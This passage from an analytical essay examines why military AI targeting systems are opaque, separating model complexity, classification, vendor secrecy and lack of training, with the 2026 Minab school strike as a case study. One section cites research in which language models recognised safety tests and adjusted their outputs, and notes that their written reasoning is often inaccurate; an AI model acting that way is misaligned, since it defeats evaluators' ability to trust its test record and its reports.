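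Evidence from other fields is less encouraging. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) observes that building an equally accurate readable model takes a great deal of specialist knowledge, so readability may require more work rather than a loss of accuracy. It also cites physicists at the Large Hadron Collider who expected neural networks to bring a trade-off between performance and readability. Whether that trade-off exists is hard to settle, partly because there is no objective measure of how interpretable a model is, according to *Improving Explanations* (2026).

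Engineers can reduce a language model's complexity during training by forcing most of its weights to be zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compared such models with ordinary ones that predicted text about equally well. The researchers stripped each model down to its "circuit" for a simple task, the smallest set of connections that could still do it. The circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that more zeros generally mean worse performance, that this training takes substantially more computing power, and that models are hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. By comparison, the largest model in Young's study had 685 billion parameters.

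A military that ranks supply routes with a model nobody can follow has probably chosen that complexity, but it would give up much more by avoiding complexity in a model that summarises intercepts.

Complexity and secrecy have different remedies, even when a vendor chose the complexity. If a company withholds its test results, somebody has read them, and a contract clause can require their release. Tran holds that the opacity of a complex model isn't just a product of secrecy or poor documentation. A vendor that picked a complex model to avoid questions deserves blame, but a court order against it would produce only more numbers, without explaining the model. The objection is still useful to the officials who buy the system, because they can make the vendor justify its choice of model while a simpler one is possible.

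Kroll's argument is more convincing for the other kinds of understanding. Records of how engineers designed a system almost always exist, but they generally don't reach the people who need to review it. When nobody can repeat a run, the cause is usually poor engineering, because even a program that uses random numbers can be built to repeat its steps exactly. The people who build and buy a system therefore largely control design knowledge and run transparency, but they have much less control over functional transparency.

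### A boundary that moves with research

The line between lack of training and complexity depends on whether a skilled person could follow the system, and what skilled people can do changes over time. Earlier work on sparse models started from a chosen behaviour and looked for the weights behind it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a method that starts from a single weight. The researchers disable the weight, run the original and altered models on the same text, and measure how much their predictions differ at each word or part of a word. They then collect the passages that account for 90 per cent of the difference, which suggest what the weight does.

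Complexity makes the weight opaque until someone develops a method for explaining it. After that, an engineer who hasn't learned the method has a training problem, although the model is the same. Wood and Rebera's distinction between systems that are opaque in practice and those that are opaque in principle has the same difficulty. One of their examples of opacity in principle is a system whose underlying mathematics may not "yet" be known, but such a system may be opaque only until someone works the mathematics out.

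The boundary also depends on the question. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, imagine someone asking why a car is red. Possible answers are that it reflects light of a certain wavelength, that somebody painted it, that its owner likes red, or that the dealer had no other colour. All four may be true, but which of them explain the colour to the person asking depends on what that person knows and wants to do. Similarly, knowing that a detector scores long sheds beside railways too high could be all the explanation a commander needs to reject a target, but an engineer trying to repair the detector would still need to know why it does so.

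The boundary between lack of training and model complexity is blurred, but a commander can still use it. Humphreys defines opacity relative to a time, so the same model can become less opaque from one year to the next. On any given day, a headquarters can ask whether anyone with full access and current methods could answer its question about the model. If someone could, it should find or train such a person. If no one could, it should stop searching for an expert and limit how it uses the model. The case is harder when a dozen researchers could answer but none of them works for the military. The headquarters then strictly lacks training, but it would be wise to act as if the problem were complexity until it can hire someone.

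The boundary can also move backwards, because a method that works on small sparse models explains little about a much larger new model with few zero weights. One possible way round this, from the 2025 work on sparse circuits, is to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states.

### When a contractor builds a classified system

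When a company builds a detector under a secret contract and trains it on classified images, the weights are both a state secret and a trade secret. One could argue that classification and vendor secrecy are then a single source of opacity, and that the distinction between them is only legal.

Evidence from civilian agencies indirectly lends this some support. Cofone and Strandburg report that public bodies that buy algorithms take on their vendors' confidentiality terms and, to avoid oversight, occasionally claim secrecy for tools they built themselves. New York City officials, for instance, have cited trade secrecy as one reason for not disclosing how the city's school admissions lottery works. A military could just as easily adopt a contractor's reasons for secrecy as its own.

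But both owners still have to agree to any release, and the arguments that might persuade them differ. Cofone and Strandburg argue that when a public body commissions a custom system, the price already covers the cost of inventing it, so the developer doesn't need secrecy to recover its investment. An official could use that argument to remove the company's claim to secrecy before signing the contract. The argument doesn't apply to the state, which hides the images because an enemy might learn from them what its satellites can see. The executive order on classification that President Obama signed in 2009 also barred officials from classifying information to restrain competition, so they couldn't simply use their own secrecy powers on a company's behalf.

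Classification and vendor secrecy overlap in one respect, since an officer without the right clearance may need help from someone with more access to find out whether the government or the vendor is withholding information.

### Whether the list is complete

A fifth source of opacity would have to leave someone ignorant about a system even when the other four were absent. The convoy tool is useful for testing candidates because none of the four affects an army programmer who uses it. The programmer has the code, is allowed to read it and has the skill to follow it, and each of the tool's rules is simple.

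Lack of time passes the test. If the programmer has only two minutes to search 300 rules, the search may end before it shows why the tool rejected the coast road. Rost describes the same problem in an institution. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. Its staff can review any one of them, but reviewing them all strains the agency. Reviewing the riskiest first is sensible, but whatever staff leave unreviewed stays unknown. Rost calls this "complexity opacity", although no single device has to be complex. Lack of time is a fifth source, even though it long predates AI and isn't specific to it. The remedy is to allow more time or send fewer cases.

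Lost records also count as a separate source of opacity. Suppose someone changed the rules on Monday without keeping a copy, and the programmer wants to know why the tool sent Sunday's convoy inland. A security clearance, a new contract, more training or a simpler program wouldn't bring the old rules back. If a vendor had a copy, the problem would be vendor secrecy, but once the vendor deletes it, even a willing vendor can't help. Wood and Rebera mention a more unusual case, in which a system may rewrite its own program while operating, so that nobody can be certain afterwards which code was running. The loss mainly affects run transparency, and the only real remedy is to keep records from the start.

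Poor interfaces are harder to place. Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, group them with missing documentation and institutional secrecy as "accidental" opacity, which better practice can often fix. They contrast this with "per se" opacity, which comes from a model's complexity. In one of their examples, a welfare agency's algorithm rejects applicants without explanation, and an audit finds unclear language, missing documentation and no way to appeal. The agency then gives specific reasons and cites the rules, which makes the decisions much easier to contest, although the system remains complex. These two categories are too broad for a headquarters, because "accidental" opacity would include classification, which is deliberate and often justified.

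When an interface shows information in a form that the user can't read, as the convoy tool did, the problem belongs with lack of training. None of the four sources explains the problem when an interface omits the information, as the briefing slide omitted the age of the satellite photograph. Nobody was keeping the date from the commander, and anyone could have understood it. This omission belongs with lost records, because in both cases the organisation had the information and failed to keep it or pass it on. An omission is easier to repair than a lost record if the commander thinks to ask.

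The last candidate is a model whose stated reasons are inaccurate, as is often the case in language models' written reasoning, or whose behaviour changes during a test. Rost treats this change in behaviour as a separate type, "adversarial opacity", and cites research in which leading models recognised safety tests with nearly 80 per cent accuracy and adjusted their outputs. Rost argues that disclosure fails here, because an evaluator with the weights and training logs may still be unable to tell what the model will do in use.

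The much older Volkswagen emissions case suggests otherwise. The company wrote software that made its cars appear cleaner in tests than they were on the road. Because people had written the instructions, an engineer with access to the code could have found them, so the source of opacity was vendor secrecy. A learned model's different behaviour under test is hidden because nobody can read the weights well enough to find it, so the source is intrinsic complexity. If researchers learned to read the weights, they could catch the model misreporting its reasons or recognising a test.

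It still deserves separate attention because it weakens one of the main remedies for complexity. A military that can't understand how a model works normally relies on the model's test record, but that record is much weaker evidence if the model can recognise when it is being tested. An image detector that only scores buildings is unlikely to do this, but a language model that helped write the warehouse's entry might.

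## When several sources of opacity act together

The engineer who spent a month with the detector had both full access and the skill to use that access. In most headquarters, no one person has both. The officer who is allowed to read the intercept can't read code, and the person who can read the code works for the vendor and isn't allowed to see the intercept. A remedy for one source of opacity can therefore fail because of another.

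### How one source blocks the remedy for another

Suppose the detector labels a building in a second port a missile store, and soldiers find furniture inside. If the vendor's engineers could see the drone frames behind the label, they might notice at once that snow had covered the skylights, which the detector uses to recognise commercial depots. But the frames are secret because they show how well the drone's camera works in poor light, and the engineers have no clearances. They receive only a message that the detector "underperformed at a coastal site", which gives them almost nothing to work on, so the fault remains in the next version.

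The military's testers have the opposite problem. They can see the frames, run the detector on a hundred of them and count the mistakes. But if the vendor withholds the weights and the training data, the testers can look for the cause only by altering pictures one feature at a time, and they may never think to test skylights. The testers know that the detector fails, and the engineers could probably work out why, but neither group is allowed to show the other what it has.

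Clearing the engineers or bringing in cleared evaluators would solve this, but either takes months. A faster way is to substitute other pictures for the secret ones. If the testers suspect that snow causes the mistake, they can collect commercial satellite photographs of snow-covered depots, check that the detector makes the same mistake on them, and send those photographs to the vendor. This fails if the mistake depends on something specific to the secret camera.

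Secrecy also hinders training. The furniture depot would be the best lesson for officers about to use the detector, but an instructor can't show the frames to a class that includes people without clearances. The vendor's confidentiality terms may also cover the error rates. So the class hears about the husky and the wolf, and learns that image models make silly mistakes but not which ones this detector makes. A classified course would reach only some of the officers and exclude most of the allies. The instructor could instead rebuild the case around an invented building and commercial photographs, which would keep most of the lesson.

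A disclosure clause can fail to remedy vendor secrecy if the official who negotiates it lacks technical training. An official who does not know that the detector's results vary by place and season will ask for its accuracy, receive the figure of 93 per cent, and have no grounds for complaint.

Complexity makes classification harder to lift. A declassification officer can black out three lines of a transcript and release the rest, but no one can do the same with the part of a model's weights that came from the LANTERN transcripts. A small amount of compartmented training data may therefore prevent engineers and testers from examining the whole model when they otherwise would.

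### When an explanation gives away a source

Explanation software can cause a leak of its own. Suppose a later version of the platform adds up evidence from pictures and from intelligence reports. The average building at the port scores 0.10 and the warehouse scores 0.91, so an explanation in the style of SHAP has to divide the difference of 0.81 among the pieces of evidence:

- fence: 0.26
- lorries at night: 0.18
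- long roof: 0.10
- LANTERN call: 0.27

The joint commander is not on the LANTERN list. If the screen shows only the values for the fence, the lorries and the roof, which total 0.54, anyone who adds them up will notice that 0.27 is missing and guess that a secret source points to the warehouse.

The designer could hide the gap by raising the other three figures by half, to 0.39, 0.27 and 0.15, so that they add up to 0.81. But the explanation would then be false. An analyst who discovered that the lorries belonged to the furniture ferry would think a third of the evidence had gone, when less than a quarter had.

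A better choice is a line that reads "other intelligence: 0.27". It works like a tear line, because the commander learns that other intelligence exists and can ask its owner for a description. Even this may reveal too much on a screen that allies share. If the number rises from zero to 0.27 on Tuesday night, a spy in the coalition headquarters can report the date, and the two men may remember what they said on the telephone that evening. The owner of the intercept may then decide to give the allies no explanation.

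### Deeks's double black box

The best-known account of how secrecy and AI combine is the "double black box" that Ashley Deeks describes in an essay for Just Security. The outer box is national security decision-making, which is classified and hard for outsiders to oversee. The inner box is the AI system, whose users and even programmers generally can't see why it made a recommendation.

She is mainly concerned about the people outside the outer box, whose job is to check that the government acts lawfully and effectively and can justify what it does. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of her book, gives examples. Legislators may not know what makes an AI-powered weapon fail, or whether officials used AI to write an important intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Judges have to wait for somebody to bring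 a case, and then tend to defer to the executive. The public mostly depends on legislators and judges to do this checking.

A commander is inside the outer box of secrecy and can question an analyst, order another drone flight or refuse the target, none of which a senator can do. Deeks includes people like the commander in the problem, since she writes that even those who make the decisions can't fully understand how they are made. But the problem is different for them, because secrecy shuts a joint commander out of only one compartment, and a phone call to the right office might fix that.

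Her inner box also includes sources of opacity other than complexity. Patel quotes her warning that companies could misrepresent how reliable their systems are or resist sharing data and algorithms with the government. A contract can address some of these problems. She also expects government lawyers, who are inside the outer box, to struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially when a contractor trained it.

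Deeks proposes a long list of remedies, most of them adapted from existing procedures:

- a law on high-risk national security AI, modelled on the one for covert action, which could require the president to approve such uses;
- reports to Congress, with prompt notice of certain decisions;
- a joint congressional committee on AI with a permanent staff;
- early advice from government lawyers on whether to use a tool at all, and with which data;
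- a review of high-risk tools by several agencies together;
- an independent expert board;
- pressure from allies and technology companies, which sometimes see what Congress can't.

The lawyers' advice and the agencies' review would help a commander most, because both come before the system reaches the headquarters and are done by people who can see secret material. Reviewers could approve the detector for inland depots but require a second source at ports, and the commander would receive that limit as an ordinary instruction. Allied pressure could help the coalition commander, whose government can refuse to fly the strike until it receives a description of the sources.

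A commander would learn nothing about the warehouse from presidential approval of a whole class of tools. Reports to Congress would help only indirectly. If the Pentagon had to report the detector's error rates by season, it would first have to get them from the vendor, and could then send them to the port as well. Patel similarly argues that preparing detailed disclosures would strengthen the agencies' internal overseers.

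Patel doubts that some of the other proposals would work. Rules for notifying Congress of a covert operation are designed for a single, identifiable event, while a battlefield system may run around the clock. With hundreds of targets a day, a notice for each would overwhelm the reader, so Congress would have to decide which ones mattered. Patel also doubts that companies would restrain the government. Anthropic did insist on two restrictions, but the Pentagon excluded it as a result. According to *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026), an account of a lecture in March, Deeks herself says that none of these outside checks is perfect and is sceptical that international agreements would achieve much.

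### Telling the sources apart when one hides another

An engineer who has tried and failed to explain a model can honestly call it a black box, but an institution can also use the phrase to avoid answering questions. Suppose a parliamentary inquiry asks why the detector mistook the furniture depot for a missile store, and the ministry replies that modern AI is too complex to explain. That may be true of the detector's general rule. But the ministry also knows that the vendor tested the detector on hardly any ports in winter, and its contract forbids it to disclose this. The inquiry would have learned more from that fact than from a full account of the weights. Complexity is a convenient excuse because nobody seems to be responsible for it, whereas someone is responsible for agreeing to the contract.

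Officials can also say an explanation is classified when nobody has one. A general who is told that the method is "compartmented" may assume that someone with access knows why a detector flagged a particular warehouse.

Secrecy and complexity leave different evidence. A classified fact normally has a marking and an owner, and a commercial secret has a clause in a contract. In both cases someone already knows the answer. If complexity is the cause, there should be a record of failed attempts to explain the system, showing which engineers had full access, what they tried and what they found. A ministry with no such record has shown only that nobody tried to explain the system. Lack of training is the easiest cause to test for, because the ministry can give the same papers to a trained colleague and see whether they understand them.

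Narrow questions are better than broad ones for identifying which source of opacity is responsible. "How does it work?" allows almost any reply, while "How many port buildings did the testers try in winter?" calls for a number, which can be counted however complex the model is. Complexity also doesn't prevent anyone from giving the date of the photograph, the version of the model or the name of the person who last changed the label. If the answer to one of these questions is "black box", somebody is withholding the information or has lost it. Complexity is a plausible answer only to questions about the model's general rule or how its weights carry it out.

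If doubt remains, the inquiry can send one person who has a security clearance and has signed the vendor's confidentiality agreement. That person may not be able to make the answer public but can report that an answer exists.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children.

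In March, officials told Michigan Public (2026) and the Washington Post (2026) that a preliminary inquiry pointed to the American military. Airwars records that by June the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Pentagon had still not published its findings on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Most of what is known comes from satellite pictures and anonymous officials, so the full report could change the account.

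The data is the best documented part. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis that found the school stood less than 100 yards from the base and had been inside its perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays the Los Angeles Times's account of what happened next. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that nobody had linked to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late.

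An official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the targets did not know the building was a school (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, 2026). Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official, said that staff cuts had also stopped one office's work on updating another safeguard, the lists of protected sites, which were already known to be out of date.

Cohen reports for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed warnings in their databases that the intelligence was badly out of date. Two sources gave "expediency" as the reason.

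The role of AI is less clear. Senior officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets in the campaign (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*), and O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with its help. Neither report shows that Maven proposed this building. In March, officials called AI an "unlikely" cause, according to a New York Times report cited in Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. Former military officials thought the base came from a target list that people had compiled over decades (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*).

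In September, American media reported a narrower role for AI. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary of that coverage by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that Pentagon investigators attributed the attack on an Iranian primary school to flawed intelligence, old imagery and over-reliance on AI. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent target information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying defects in the intelligence.

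The March and September reports are compatible. The software could have contributed to the strike without choosing the school, if people skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify existing failures without having created the faulty intelligence. American forces made comparable mistakes before Maven was so widely used. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) lists a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike on misidentified civilians that killed ten.

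#### Which sources of opacity were involved

Model complexity has the least support as an explanation. No public account describes the staff needing to understand a model's output and being unable to. The staff needed to know how old the intelligence was and what the building was now used for, and neither fact was hidden in a model's weights.

No report accuses Palantir of withholding information before the strike. Whether the staff lacked training or design knowledge depends on what they had been told about Maven's checks. If a manual or course explained that Maven did not look for old data, they misunderstood information they had, which is a lack of training. If nobody told them, they lacked design knowledge, and the fault could lie with the company, the officials who bought the system, or both. The contract and training materials would probably settle this, but they are not public.

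The analyst's discovery reportedly failed to reach the commanders because the tool and the database were not connected. This was a failure to pass on records within an organisation, which falls outside the four sources. Classification does not seem to have been the obstacle, and the information was hardly secret, since commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.

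If CNN's sources are right, the commanders who bypassed the warnings knew that their data was old. In that case, they took the risk deliberately, and better explanations would not have prevented it.

Those warnings are hard to reconcile with the staff who expected Maven to provide them. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) places the alerts in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, but the coverage does not establish whether that platform was Maven. The alerts may have appeared in one system while some of the staff watched another and took the absence of an alert there as reassurance, but only the investigators can establish whether this happened.

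#### What the commanders and the public could know

The public's ignorance of the strike has different causes from the commanders'.

| Question | Commanders and planners before the strike | The public in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the building a school? | Target developers reportedly did not know, although the 2019 note and commercial pictures pointed to it | Yes |
| Was the intelligence out of date? | Warnings reportedly said so | Yes, according to news reports |
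| Did Maven check for old data? | Some staff reportedly assumed that it did | Palantir denies that this was its job, but the contract is not public |
| Did an AI model propose or rank the building? | The planners or the system's logs could probably have told them | Not known |
| Who decided to bypass the warnings? | The people involved knew | Not known |

The commanders could have found out most of what they needed. Albergotti notes that an internet search might have revealed the school. If a reviewer needed ten minutes to compare each target with a recent commercial picture and a public map, a thousand targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. If the base had been on a list for years, somebody could have made this comparison well before the war. The military has an optional process, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target, but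 The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone used it here.

The government is withholding answers that the public wants about the Iran school strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April and that lawmakers were still demanding the findings in July. An official told CNN that the delay was due to the need to examine failures going back years. President Trump said that he didn't think anybody was "ever going to be able to say what happened there". Some details may be lost. But investigators had interviewed the people involved and written a report, which is evidence that the public lacks answers because of secrecy, not because nobody can find them.

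The secrecy has affected commanders as well. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had "locked down" the interviews and let only a handful of officers see them, although the interviews could have helped commanders still striking Iran to avoid similar mistakes. By early July the military had also not ordered the Defense Intelligence Agency's usual in-depth review of the strike. An official said the separate investigation was meant to replace that review. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, rather than in whether a human or a machine decides.

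### Which remedy to try first

The commander at the port can't try every remedy before deciding about the warehouse. A simple rule from the theory of search helps with the order. Suppose one remedy takes *a* hours and has a chance *p* of giving the commander enough to decide, while another takes *b* hours and has a chance *q*, and the chances are independent. The expected time is

- *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* if the commander starts with the first;
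- *b* + (1 − *q*) × *a* if the commander starts with the second.

The first order is quicker whenever *p* ÷ *a* is greater than *q* ÷ *b*, so the commander should start with the step that has the best chance of success per hour. Suppose asking the intelligence staff to describe any hidden source takes an hour and works 30 per cent of the time, while another drone flight takes three hours and works 60 per cent of the time. Asking first takes 3.1 hours on average and flying first takes 3.4, even though the flight is more likely to succeed. If different people can carry out the two steps, it is better still to do both at once.

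The rule has to change when one remedy depends on another. The vendor's test report has almost no chance of helping a commander who can't understand it, and a technical adviser without the report is no more useful. The commander should treat the two as a single remedy and add their times together. If the combined remedy takes three hours and has a 30 per cent chance of working, the commander should try it after the drone.

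Another reason to take the easiest steps first is that they work whatever the source of the opacity. Anyone can ask how old the photograph is, look at a public map, and find out whether the drone was scanning the whole port or following a tip, without a security clearance, a vendor contract or technical training. A new drone flight takes more effort but has the same advantage.

The next requests are those that somebody can answer the same day, such as a request for a description of the LANTERN source. The commander can ask whether any restricted intelligence bears on the warehouse without knowing that the call exists. An officer on the list can answer yes or no, and then find out how much more the owner will release.

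Other remedies take weeks or months, so they can only help with later lists. Their order matters too. The military needs the contractual right to the test results and weights before evaluators can use them. It should apply for the evaluators' clearances at the same time, because clearances are slow. The course should come after the evaluation, because until then the instructor can teach only general warnings.

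For a system that is already in use, explanation software should usually come last, because it needs access to the model, people who can interpret the results, and some known failures to test the explanations against. A military that is still choosing a system should instead start by asking whether a readable model would do the job. A readable model is easier to test and teach, and if one of its rules mentions a secret source, an officer can black out that rule and release the others.

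#### When to withhold the system

Sometimes none of this can work in time. A headquarters should withhold the detector from a particular use if its error rate in those conditions is unknown or too high and nobody can check the target another way before the strike. At the port, when a general scan gives a score of 0.91, missiles are present about one time in forty, so a commander with no second source should not strike based on that score.

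A warning on the screen is a weak way to enforce this, since commanders reportedly bypassed warnings before the Minab strike. The software could instead leave port buildings off the target list until someone attaches a second source, and let only a named officer override the rule, with a written reason. Requiring a human signature may not be enough either, since witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not guarantee control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, wants allied governments to agree which judgments should stay human before they fully integrate these systems. Agreeing beforehand makes sense because it is much harder to take a tool away from staff who already depend on it.

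Withholding a system has risks. If the warehouse does hold missiles, the enemy may fire them while the headquarters waits for a second source. The alternative to the detector may also be worse. The building in Minab, for example, seems to have come from a list that people maintained by hand. The headquarters therefore has to compare the detector with whatever would replace it.

A military could also keep an opaque model but use it to question targets instead of proposing them. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for a system that automatically compares targets with public services such as Google Maps and sends anomalies to a human reviewer. A false alarm would then lead to a few minutes of review or a delayed strike, so the staff would need to understand much less about how the model works. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian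 harm, and so don't get them.

Such a tool could repeat the mistake that investigators reportedly found at Central Command if staff assumed that the software had checked every building it didn't flag. The screen should therefore distinguish "checked, nothing found" from "not checked" and show the date of the data.
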